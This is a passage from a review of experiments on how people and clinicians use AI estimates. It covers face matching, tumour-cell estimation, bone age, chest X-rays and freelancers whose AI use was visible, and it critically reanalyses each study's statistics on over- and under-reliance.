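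Other experiments also find that disclosing the AI's accuracy has little effect. In the age task, it hardly changed people's estimates. Carragher and Hancock, whose face-matching study Kokje and colleagues summarise, used two AI systems with very different accuracies and told only half of the participants how accurate they were. People relied more on the better AI whether or not they had been told, and the two groups performed about equally well. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Yin and colleagues in which the effect of a stated accuracy could change with the accuracy people observed. A stated figure may therefore matter most before people have used the AI.

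### Rare mismatches and similarity ratings

In most face-matching experiments, half of the pairs are mismatches, but at a border very few travellers carry someone else's passport. In their second experiment, Kokje and colleagues gave 78 people blocks in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Overall accuracy and the effect of wrong advice did not differ significantly between blocks, although people leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare. Each block had 40 pairs, so the 5% block contained only two mismatches, which makes this weak evidence about how well people with AI help would catch impostors.

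The third experiment added a similarity rating, such as "25% similar", to the AI's answer. Among 75 participants, the ratings raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and made people more certain. The accuracy gain came entirely from pairs the AI got right. On pairs it got wrong, accuracy was slightly lower with ratings, though that difference could be due to chance.

This is disappointing because people could have used the ratings to decide when to look again. When the AI was wrong, its rating tended to be near the cut-off between match and mismatch. Instead, showing the rating seems to have made the AI's answer more convincing in general.

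### Guidance that is right half the time

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, and gave them guidance that was right half the time. Such guidance gives no useful information when the two possible answers are equally common. The researchers labelled it as coming from either AI or people, did not say how accurate it was, and gave no feedback during the main task.

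Participants agreed with the guidance on 76% of faces when it was right and 43% when it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used it strategically, but much of that gap would exist even if nobody had read the guidance. In an earlier study, people working alone judged such faces correctly 67% of the time, so they would have agreed with right guidance on 67% of faces and with wrong guidance on 33%. The guidance therefore raised agreement by about 9 points when it was right and 10 when it was wrong. The resulting gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled, and overall accuracy was 66%.

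Participants still seemed to distinguish somewhat between good and bad advice. By Tejeda and colleagues' formulas, they switched in about 27% of disagreements when the guidance was right and about 15% when it was wrong. Perhaps they were less sure of the faces they would have misjudged. Reliance can follow actual accuracy a little in this way, even without feedback, because the image itself gives people some reason to accept or reject the answer.

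Participants agreed with the guidance on an average of 48.4 of the 80 faces when it was said to come from AI and 46.9 when it was said to come from people, a difference that could be due to chance. In the AI group, participants with more favourable attitudes to AI did worse at the task, while in the human-guidance group, trust in people did not predict accuracy. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may create biases in a way that human guidance doesn't, but they report no direct test of whether the link between attitudes and accuracy differed between the two groups.

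They also report that participants were biased towards answering "real". By their definitions, though, the score they used measures how readily people followed the guidance. They calculated it from how often participants followed right and wrong guidance, and people who said they had ignored the guidance scored lower. The finding that more trusting people leaned towards "real" would then mean that more trusting people followed the guidance more readily, which is easier to explain.

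### Choosing which errors the AI makes

Inkpen and colleagues changed the kind of errors an AI made while keeping its accuracy at 75%. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. The first simulated AI caught 75% of the stalls and recognised 75% of the flowing vessels. The second caught 95% of the stalls but recognised only 55% of the flowing vessels, and the third caught 55% of the stalls and recognised 95% of the flowing vessels.

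On their own, participants recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalls, so the cautious AI was strong on the cases they more often got wrong. With its help, they caught 72% of stalls instead of 59%, and did not become worse at recognising flowing vessels, even though the AI wrongly flagged nearly half of those as stalled. They accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations, compared with about half of those from the AI that missed stalls. Some participants said that when the AI reported a stall, they went back and looked for it.

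Average accuracy across all participants rose from 66% to 73%, with no clear difference between the three AIs. The cautious AI did show a benefit among the 33 players of middling ability.

| AI | Middling players' accuracy alone | With AI | Players who beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 66% | 70% | 2 of 12 |
| Misses stalls | 68% | 72% | 5 of 13 |
| Reports too many stalls | 70% | 80% | 6 of 8 |

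The size of this advantage is uncertain because only eight middling players used the cautious AI. But the advantage fits the finding by Hemmer and colleagues that an AI is a better adviser if it errs on different images than people do. So if people tend to guess low when they estimate crowds, an AI that tends to guess high would be a better adviser.

The weakest players' accuracy rose from 51% to 67%, while the strongest players' stayed at 88%. Inkpen and colleagues say the strongest players could generally tell when to follow the AI, because they agreed with about 91% of its right recommendations and 20% of its wrong ones. But they would have agreed with about 88% of the right ones and 12% of the wrong ones if they had ignored the AI, so they may have made little use of it.

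Most players didn't know what kind of errors their AI made. Only 5 of the 16 who answered this question about the cautious AI said that it made more errors on flowing vessels. They could still benefit from its advice because they could check the video. Players rated the AI's performance 2.45 out of 5 on average when they received feedback after every video and 3.32 when the feedback stopped, although its accuracy was 75% throughout. Without feedback, they may have noticed fewer of its mistakes.

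### Delaying advice or giving it on request

People who look at an image before they see the AI's answer may be less likely to accept a wrong answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI that was right on 92.5% of face pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately on half of the pairs and could request it on the other half. They requested it only 26.5% of the time, and their overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions.

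This hid two opposite effects. The regression estimates, for a typical participant and pair, that accuracy on pairs the AI got wrong was 81% when people had not requested the answer, 69% when they saw it immediately and 62% when they had requested it. On pairs the AI got right, the corresponding figures were 94%, 96% and 97%. People probably asked when they were unsure, and unsure people are more likely to accept whatever they see. Because the AI was right about 12 times as often as it was wrong, a small loss on the pairs it got right cancelled a large gain on the pairs it got wrong.

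In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but could request its similarity rating. They requested it for 20% of the pairs the AI got wrong and 12% of those it got right. After requesting a rating, they followed the AI less and were less accurate on pairs it had got right. Kokje and colleagues think people ask for an answer when they can't decide, and for a rating when they already doubt the AI's answer.

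Earlier studies of explanations on request have had conflicting results. According to Kokje and colleagues, Papenkordt found that asking for explanations increased reliance on AI. Buçinca and colleagues found less over-reliance when explanations were given on request, but they combined these results with results from other ways of delaying explanations.

In the last face-matching experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They switched in 59% of disagreements when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from about 88% to 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%. When they overrode the AI, they were right about 54% of the time. Campagner and colleagues proved that a person must be right in more than half of their overrides to improve on a more accurate AI. Final accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with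 immediate advice.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. This conclusion fits the experiment with answers on request, but the breakdown of errors in this one suggests the opposite.

| Errors, as a share of all decisions | Advice shown immediately | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer although the AI was right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
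| Same wrong answer as the AI, advice shown | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Same wrong answer as the AI, advice never shown | 0% | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The paper counts only the second row as over-reliance, but that row is not comparable between the two columns. With immediate advice, it includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. With delayed advice, those people never saw the AI's answer and fall into the third row. The delay therefore appears to cut over-reliance by more than half, although the second and third rows together total 2.82% with delayed advice and 2.12% with immediate advice. The small overall gain came from people rejecting right answers less often, so in this experiment the delay reduced under-reliance. Each block had only three pairs on which the AI was wrong, so any conclusion about over-reliance is uncertain.

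### Older work on automated aids and the 70% rule

Psychologists studied automated aids in simple visual tasks long before they studied neural networks. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) gave people a 93% reliable aid for judging dot displays and compared the results with seven statistical models of how two judgements might combine. They started from the premise that people with such aids often do worse than an ideal combination of their own and the aid's judgements would.

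One explanation is that people adjust too little to the aid's advice. When an aid says "signal", a person should need less evidence to say "signal" too, but may not reduce the evidence they require by enough. Suppose someone is right 85% of the time alone, the aid is right 93% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the two answers are equally common. With the aid, the person would be right 94.9% of the time if they made the ideal adjustment, but only 93.1% if they made half of it, which is hardly better than the aid alone.

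In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley then changed how the aid presented its answer and found no effect on how much people depended on it. The weak results for similarity ratings fit this finding, but the noisy-image follow-up suggests that the display can matter for some assistants. Bartlett and McCarley have since worked with Carragher and Hancock to apply their benchmarks to face matching.

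A well-known rule of thumb from this older work, given in a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, is that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. The rule may be fair as an average over the tasks they reviewed, but later experiments give little reason to treat it as a fixed limit. The weakest noisy-image assistant helped people who were more accurate than it was. Guidance that was right only half the time was useless and took effort to read, yet it left accuracy on real and generated faces almost unchanged.

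Whether an aid helps depends on its reliability and on the person using it. Under the same assumptions as before, someone who is right 60% of the time would reach 70% by making ideal use of a 70% reliable aid, while someone who is right 85% of the time would reach only 87%. If the second person treated the aid as 93% reliable, their accuracy would fall to 82%. The number of possible answers also matters, since 70% reliability is modest with two categories but impressive with 16.

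## Studies of clinicians estimating from medical images

Clinicians usually become more accurate when they see an AI's estimate, and those who are least accurate alone tend to improve most, as in the age experiments. The size of the improvement varies widely. Two junior doctors estimating bone age cut their errors by more than three-quarters, while 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays hardly improved. These clinicians judged stored images, so their answers didn't affect any patient's care, unlike in trials in working hospitals.

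### Estimating the percentage of tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tissue sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of its cells are tumour cells. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation, which can lead to the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists usually judge by eye.

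Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff (25 pathologists, two residents and one other) to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of breast and bowel tissue. Their AI found individual cells, labelled each as tumour or not, and calculated the percentage. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because the researchers had trained it on only one of the three collections the images came from.

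Participants first estimated every image without the AI. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again, this time seeing the AI's percentage and with the option to view the cells it had marked. In each session, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still enter an answer after the countdown ended.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
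|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Fitted weight on own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Fitted weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant, but some of it may come from practice, because the session with AI always came second. This comparison also sets people using AI only against unaided people, so it doesn't test complementarity. Rosbach and colleagues mention that some participants consistently beat the AI and others did worse.

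### How far the pathologists moved

Across all the images, the fitted weights were 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the person's own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a moderate anchoring effect, though whether the AI's influence is a bias depends on its accuracy.

The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. A pathologist's estimate from two weeks earlier only approximates what that pathologist would have estimated without AI in the second session. Because the AI's estimate is also correlated with the true percentage, the regression attributes to the AI some of what the earlier estimate misses.

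Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the AI is typically off by 12. Suppose also that a pathologist makes two errors of about 10 points each, one that recurs whenever they see the same image and one that changes from session to session. If this pathologist ignored the AI, the regression would still give it a weight of about 0.26. If they moved a quarter of the way towards the AI, the regression would give a weight of 0.44, which is what Rosbach and colleagues found. The true weight could therefore be between about 0.25 and 0.44, depending on how consistent pathologists are.

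In an appendix, the researchers split the estimates by whether the AI's estimate or the person's first estimate was closer to the truth. People gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was better than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was worse. The researchers stress that people could not fully disregard the worse advice, but the gap between the two weights could equally suggest that people were good at telling good advice from bad.

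Both readings are shaky because the split depends on the first estimate. When a pathologist happened to guess badly in the first session, the AI was more likely to be closer to the truth. A fresh guess would then tend to be better, and so nearer to the AI's, even without the AI's advice. The pathologists may well have had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but less than the difference between 0.74 and 0.30 suggests.

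### Time pressure

With the countdown running, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The average normalised weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Earlier research on automated aids was divided about the effect of time pressure, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on an aid when hurried and another in which they relied less.

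Relying more on the AI under the countdown was probably sensible, because the countdown made the pathologists less accurate but did not affect the AI. If the AI were typically off by 14 points and its errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the pathologists', the best weight to give its estimate would rise from 0.48 to 0.56, about as much as the observed weight did. With AI help, the pathologists were only half a point less accurate under the countdown than without it.

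Part of the rise may not reflect reliance, because hurried estimates are probably less repeatable, and less repeatable estimates increase both the fitted weight on the AI and the normalised weight. The researchers also acknowledge that a countdown for each image is an unusual kind of pressure, since pathologists in a hospital feel rushed by the number of samples waiting.

### Experience and confidence

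More experienced participants moved their estimates less. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and the normalised weight fell by 0.06 with each step up, which implies a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced. But only two participants had under 5 years of experience and 15 had over 15, so the result mostly reflects differences among already experienced pathologists. Experienced pathologists may also give more consistent estimates from one session to the next, which would lower their normalised weight even if they used the AI just as much.

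The normalised weight on the AI's advice was 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, though this association was at the edge of statistical significance. The weight was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the estimate made with AI.

Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI makes people depend on it more. It is just as plausible that depending on the AI makes people feel more confident, because participants rated their confidence after entering each estimate. Someone who has just adopted the AI's number has reason to feel confident, since their estimate matches a second opinion. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 when the AI was present.

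Inside Precision Medicine describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions misled even highly experienced radiologists, though less than they misled junior ones.

### The 7% automation bias figure

Rosbach and colleagues report automation bias in 38 of 560 assisted estimates (about 7%). In these cases, the participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing, but the assisted estimate was on the wrong side, as was the AI's. In another 29 cases, the participant moved from the wrong side to the correct side, in agreement with the AI.

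We cannot attribute all 38 cases to the AI, because no group estimated the images a second time without it. If a pathologist's estimates of an image averaged 22% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the first estimate would fall below 25% and the second above it in about 24% of pairs of sessions. If the true percentage was below 25% and the AI's was above, each of those changes would count as automation bias, even if the pathologist never looked at the AI's answer. The 29 helpful changes include ordinary variation for the same reason.

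The denominator is also a problem because it includes all 560 estimates, while a harmful reversal can happen only when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. If there were 100 such cases, the 38 reversals would be a rate of 38%. If there were 200, it would be 19%. Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% is close to the 6% to 11% found in other medical fields and take this as a sign that the bias is robust. The similarity is weak evidence of that, because the percentage depends on how often the AI in each study was wrong.

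The same problem affects a claim in an earlier report on the experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The report describes the pathologists as largely unwilling to accept advice that contradicted them, because they accepted it only 67 times. Whether 67 is few depends on how often the AI contradicted them, not on the total of 560 estimates.

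More changes moved estimates to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side, yet average error fell because estimates can move much closer to the truth without crossing the threshold. Which side an estimate falls on matters more than average error when deciding whether a sample is fit for DNA testing.

Time pressure did not change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and the researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with 19 cases in each group and such widely scattered errors, this difference could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in normalised weight within these cases (0.65 against 0.58).

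### When the AI repeats a pathologist's mistake

An AI that makes the same mistake as a clinician may be more dangerous than one that makes a different mistake, because the clinician can take its agreement as confirmation. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for this effect in the same 28 people's estimates. They kept only cases in which the first and final estimates were both wrong by more than 5 points. They compared 78 cases in which the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction with 139 in which it was further away.

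| | AI close to first estimate, same error | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Fitted weight on own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The researchers conclude that the AI caused confirmation bias. The results do suggest that people feel surer when an AI agrees with them, as Schultze and colleagues found with human advice. But the extra confidence was reasonable given what participants knew. They could not know that both estimates were wrong, and agreement between two judges is usually a good sign unless they tend to make the same mistakes.

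The difference in weights is harder to interpret. The researchers limited the first group to cases where the AI's estimate, the first estimate and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction, but they didn't restrict the second group this way. Selecting cases partly by their final estimates can by itself change the fitted weights. People also tend to give less weight to very distant advice, as Schultze's students did. If the AI's estimate and the person's first estimate are both too high, moving to the AI's number helps whenever it is closer to the truth.

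They expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias and found the opposite. Without the countdown, each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's left the final estimate another 0.65 points from the AI's. With the countdown, the figure was 0.56. But the same figures would result if people always moved 35% of the way towards the AI's estimate without the countdown and 44% with it. The apparent drop in confirmation bias may therefore only reflect greater reliance on the AI under time pressure.

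### Bone age

Doctors estimate a child's bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity, from an X-ray of the hand. They compare about a dozen bones with standard pictures and score each one. In two studies in Chinese hospitals, doctors had AI help with this task, and the judgement of more experienced doctors was used as the correct answer.

In *Clinical application of artificial intelligence in longitudinal image analysis of bone age* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), two junior doctors estimated bone age from 290 X-rays of children with growth hormone deficiency. Their average errors were 2.27 and 2.28 years without AI, and 0.494 and 0.488 years with it. The AI alone had an error of 0.489 years.

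The doctors seem to have accepted the AI's estimates almost entirely. The AI had already filled in a score for each bone, and the doctors only had to change the ones they disagreed with. Their average estimates with AI were 7.37 and 7.36 years, and the AI's was 7.37. Zhang and colleagues point out that one doctor with AI came within a year of the correct answer on 91.7% of X-rays, compared with 91.0% for the AI alone, but that is a difference of two X-rays.

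The doctors were right to copy the AI. When an AI's error is less than a quarter of the doctor's, the doctor's own estimate improves on the AI's only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.2. The doctors also finished the whole set faster, in 245 and 420 minutes instead of 708 and 802.

Zhang and colleagues also had the two doctors reassess 62 of the X-rays six months later. Each doctor's average estimate fell by almost a year without AI, but changed by about 0.2 years or less with it. The drop without AI shows how much repeated estimates can differ without new advice, although the tumour-cell study had a much shorter gap between estimates.

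Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Bone Age Assessment to Improve the Accuracy and Consistency*, tested nine doctors at three levels of experience. Each doctor assessed the bone age of 158 children without AI and 158 other children with it. According to the paper's description of the method, the doctors made their own assessment when using AI, then read the AI's report and corrected their answers, but according to a figure caption they received the report first.

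| Doctors | Error without AI (years) | Error with AI (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior (over 10 years' experience) | 0.403 | 0.325 |
| Mid-level (5 to 10 years) | 0.469 | 0.344 |
| Junior (under 5 years) | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| AI alone | – | 0.332 |

With AI, the junior doctors halved their error and almost matched the senior doctors. Only the senior doctors did better with AI than the AI did alone, by 0.007 years, or less than three days of bone age. This advantage is far too small to be good evidence of complementarity, especially as the assisted and unassisted X-rays came from different children.

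The figures suggest that the senior doctors had more to add to the AI's estimates than the junior doctors did. If the correlation between the doctors' errors and the AI's was 0.3, the best possible weighting of the two estimates would have given an error of about 0.29 for the seniors and 0.33 for the juniors. To reach 0.33, the juniors would have had to move more than nine-tenths of the way to the AI's answer. Their actual error corresponds to moving about seven-tenths of the way, so they probably relied on the AI too little, even though they improved the most.

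The junior doctors in Zhang's study came closer to the AI's accuracy than those in Wang's, perhaps because the scores were already filled in. They also had more reason to defer to the AI, since their unaided errors were three times as large, although both groups used the same Chinese standard.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

The largest of these experiments found hardly any benefit from AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, last revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each possible finding, such as a clouded patch of lung. Sometimes they also saw probabilities from a 2019 AI model, the patient's clinical history, or both. The study used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

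The researchers used three designs. Most of the radiologists read different patients with and without AI. Another group read each patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and a third group read each patient first without AI and then with it. The break between readings seems to have worked, because radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's probability when they could see it but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

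The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its advice did not improve their accuracy on average, although they moved their estimates towards it. The advice made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, made the radiologists more accurate.

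To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule, using a model like the quasi-Bayesian one in the age experiment:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without the AI)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b and d both equal to 1 and measures the strength of the AI's evidence after allowing for what they already know from the X-ray. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, the mistake in Amin and colleagues' model.

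Of these mistakes, only counting the same evidence twice can make advice harmful. Giving the AI too little weight just wastes part of its help. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, and a radiologist and an AI each notice the same faint shadow and estimate 40%. The correct answer is still 40%. If the radiologist treats the AI's 40% as new evidence, the odds are multiplied by 6 and the probability rises to 80%. If they give that evidence only half its weight, the probability still rises to 62%, so a radiologist who under-weights the AI can still raise a false alarm.

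Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be best left either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists correctly combined their own judgment with the AI's prediction, many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist with AI. Unlike the bone-age doctors, the radiologists took about as long with AI as without it, so they saved no time to make up for the lack of improvement.

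The average effect combines gains for some radiologists with losses for others, according to Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?*, which reports on the same data. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, tried to identify who benefits by repeating the analysis he and Caplin had used for the age experiment. He counted a probability above 50% as a "yes" and covered 15 findings, whereas Agarwal and colleagues focus on two broad ones. By this measure, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6%, about one more correct answer in every 190.

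As in the age experiment, less accurate radiologists gained more, and among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more. A radiologist one standard deviation less accurate than average gained an extra 0.7 percentage points, and one who was one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 0.5. The link with calibration is fragile. It was strong among the radiologists who always saw the AI on a second reading but weak among those who read each patient in all four conditions, and it became statistically insignificant when Martin used a more detailed measure.

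### Endoscopists and colon lesions

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, describe clinicians who used advice much better. They asked 21 endoscopists to watch 504 short videos of growths in the colon and say whether each growth was an adenoma, a kind that can become cancer. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists watched the same videos with an AI's diagnosis on screen. The AI's output could change from frame to frame between "adenoma", "non-adenoma" and no prediction.

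Clinicians who at first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about 69% of the time. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose by a factor of 3.48 when the AI was right and fell by a factor of 1.85 when it was wrong. With those changes in odds, a clinician who alone would correctly diagnose 80% of the lesions the AI got right would reach 93%, and one who alone would correctly diagnose 60% of the lesions it got wrong would drop to 45%.

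This is fairly good evidence that the clinicians could tell good advice from bad. People who switched equally often whether the AI was right or wrong would normally show a larger change in odds when it was wrong, because they have more right answers to give up than wrong ones to correct. Random changes between sessions also matter less here than in the pathologists' 7%, because Reverberi and colleagues compared overall accuracy in the two sessions, where changes in opposite directions tend to cancel.

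The endoscopists seem to have judged the advice partly by how steady it was. They switched in 89% of disagreements when they rated the AI's confidence as very high and in 28% when they rated it as very low. Their own confidence mattered less, as they switched in 60% of disagreements when they had been very confident and about 70% when they had been very unsure. However, they rated the AI's confidence in the same session as their final diagnosis, so some may have rated it as confident because they had decided to follow it.

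The study by Reverberi and colleagues is weak evidence for complementarity. Endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% with AI. Reverberi and colleagues say the assisted endoscopists also outperformed the AI alone, but that depends on how to count the 14% of cases in which the endoscopists found the AI's output uncertain or did not notice it. The AI was 84.9% accurate if those cases are left out and 72.9% accurate if they are counted as errors. If it had guessed at random in those cases, it would have been right about 80% of the time, almost the same as the assisted endoscopists.

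Experts gained less than non-experts, partly because they were better to begin with. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, the opposite of the mammography study's result. Reverberi and colleagues attribute this to caution, since the experts tended to accept false warnings of an adenoma, and missing an adenoma is usually worse than removing a harmless growth.

### Why one study found neglect and the other good judgement

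The findings differ mainly because the two teams set different tests. Reverberi and colleagues asked whether endoscopists followed the AI more when it seemed confident and less when they were confident themselves. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether radiologists reached the probability that Bayes' rule recommends, which is harder, so clinicians can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose Bayes' rule recommends 80% after seeing the AI's advice, and a doctor moves from 40% to 55%. The doctor has accepted good advice if the study records yes or no, but has neglected the AI if it records probabilities. Kovach and colleagues found the same kind of neglect in the age experiment.

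Double counting is also easier to detect when clinicians report probabilities. If an endoscopist thinks a growth is an adenoma and the AI agrees, their answer stays the same even if they become much more certain. A radiologist who reports a probability on a slider can move it too far when the AI agrees, and researchers can measure that change.

The tasks may also have mattered. The endoscopists gave one diagnosis for each video, and a flickering label is an easy sign of doubt to read. The radiologists had a probability for each of many findings, which contains more information but takes more skill to combine with their own view. Reverberi and colleagues think their result depended mainly on how easily the endoscopists could read the AI's doubt, but they did not vary this. Giving the same clinicians the same AI's advice in both forms would show whether they are right.

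## Field experiments, hospital trials and routine use

People who use AI estimates at work have concerns that laboratory participants mostly lack. An employer may be watching, a patient's treatment may depend on the answer, and there are other images to read. In a field experiment, workers followed an AI less when an evaluator could see how often they followed it, and they made more mistakes as a result. In two randomised trials, clinicians who saw AI estimates did modestly better than those who did not. In routine use, some radiologists no longer make their own estimate and use the software's instead.

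### Workers whose use of AI was visible

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports an experiment with 450 US freelancers, hired in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. They sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories. The pictures and AI answers came from the dataset of Steyvers and colleagues. Workers first chose a category themselves. If the AI's answer differed, they could keep their own or switch. Almog told them, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

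The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited to repeat it at double the pay. A human-resources specialist would score the candidates, and all the workers knew that the specialist had been told to pick those likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same kind of AI help. Almog told 150 of them that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, and told the rest that the specialist would also see how often they had changed their answer after seeing the AI's.

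| | Only accuracy visible | Use of AI also visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI, share of all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI, share of disagreements | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The differences in switching and in final accuracy are unlikely to be due to chance. Workers whose use of AI was visible also spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but any gain in the accuracy of those answers was not statistically significant.

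Both groups relied on the AI too little, since always switching to its answer would have given them 85% accuracy. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The first group's accuracy rose by 23.8 points, whereas switching in 64% of disagreements regardless of whether the AI was right would have raised it by about 19.

Workers whose AI use was visible seem to have given up switches that were about as valuable as the ones they kept. When Almog cancelled 14% of the first group's switches at random, that group's gain fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, close to the second group's actual gain of 20.3. This fits poorly with Almog's own model, in which workers who expect a penalty for using AI first give up the switches where they are almost as confident as the AI. Giving up those switches would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

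Almog also reports that the share of workers who beat the AI's accuracy of 85% fell from 24.7% to 18.5%, and describes this as losing one successful collaboration in four. This evidence is weaker because, with groups of this size, the difference could be due to chance. A worker whose true accuracy is 79% would also score above 85% by luck about 15% of the time on 50 equally hard pictures.

### Why visibility reduced reliance

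Almog's explanation is that workers feared looking unsure of their own judgement. After the task, each worker chose one quality for the employer to praise in public feedback: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. Among workers whose AI use was private, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of those told that the feedback would also say whether they had used the AI more than average. However, the instructions also reminded the second group that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers and that the praise they chose could help with this, which may have led more of them to choose confidence. Effort was still the most common choice in both groups.

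Workers may also have wanted to hide a lack of skill. Because the AI was fairly accurate, an evaluator who saw how often a worker switched to its answer could get a good idea of how often the worker's first answer was wrong. Almog could separate the two motives by showing the evaluator the accuracy of every worker's first answers and varying only whether the switches were visible.

Reassuring workers did not make them switch more often. Half of the workers whose AI use was visible read that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform, and they switched just as rarely as the other half. Workers often said the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

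Almog also asked 93 returning workers to score 20 of their colleagues from two figures, final accuracy and use of AI. Their pay depended partly on how accurate a colleague would be in the second job, and they were more likely to be paired with someone they had scored highly. On average, they added 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 points for each percentage point of switching, so three extra switches lowered a colleague's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

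Some of this deduction, which Almog calls a penalty for using AI, may be sensible forecasting. Luck alone typically shifts a score on 50 pictures by almost 6 points, so evaluators had reason to look for other signs of ability. Someone who reached 80% by switching on 10% of the pictures must have been right on at least 70% unaided, while someone who switched on 50% to reach the same score could have been right on far fewer. Whether 0.36 was too large a deduction depends on how well AI use predicted accuracy in the second job.

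*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an earlier online experiment that removed the financial reason to care about the evaluator's opinion. In it, 220 people did the same kind of task for a bonus that depended only on whether one randomly chosen answer was correct. All of them had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won, and half knew that the caller would also compare their use of AI with the average. Expecting a stranger to comment on their use of AI apparently led them to use it less. They switched answers on 39.5% of pictures, compared with 44.0% for the other half, and their accuracy was 78.2% instead of 80.9%. More of them said they felt uncomfortable about the call (42 of 110, compared with 27 of 110).

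In that experiment, the effect appeared mainly among participants who were not white. Almog had not planned this comparison as a main test, and the larger Upwork experiment found no such difference, so the difference may have been due to chance.

Being observed could also increase reliance in other jobs. In both experiments, the act that others could see was switching to the AI. If a hospital instead reviewed every case in which a doctor overrode the AI, agreeing with it would be safer for the doctor's reputation. Almog cites evidence from Albright that an algorithm's recommendation may protect judges' reputations when they make visible mistakes.

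### The bone-age trial

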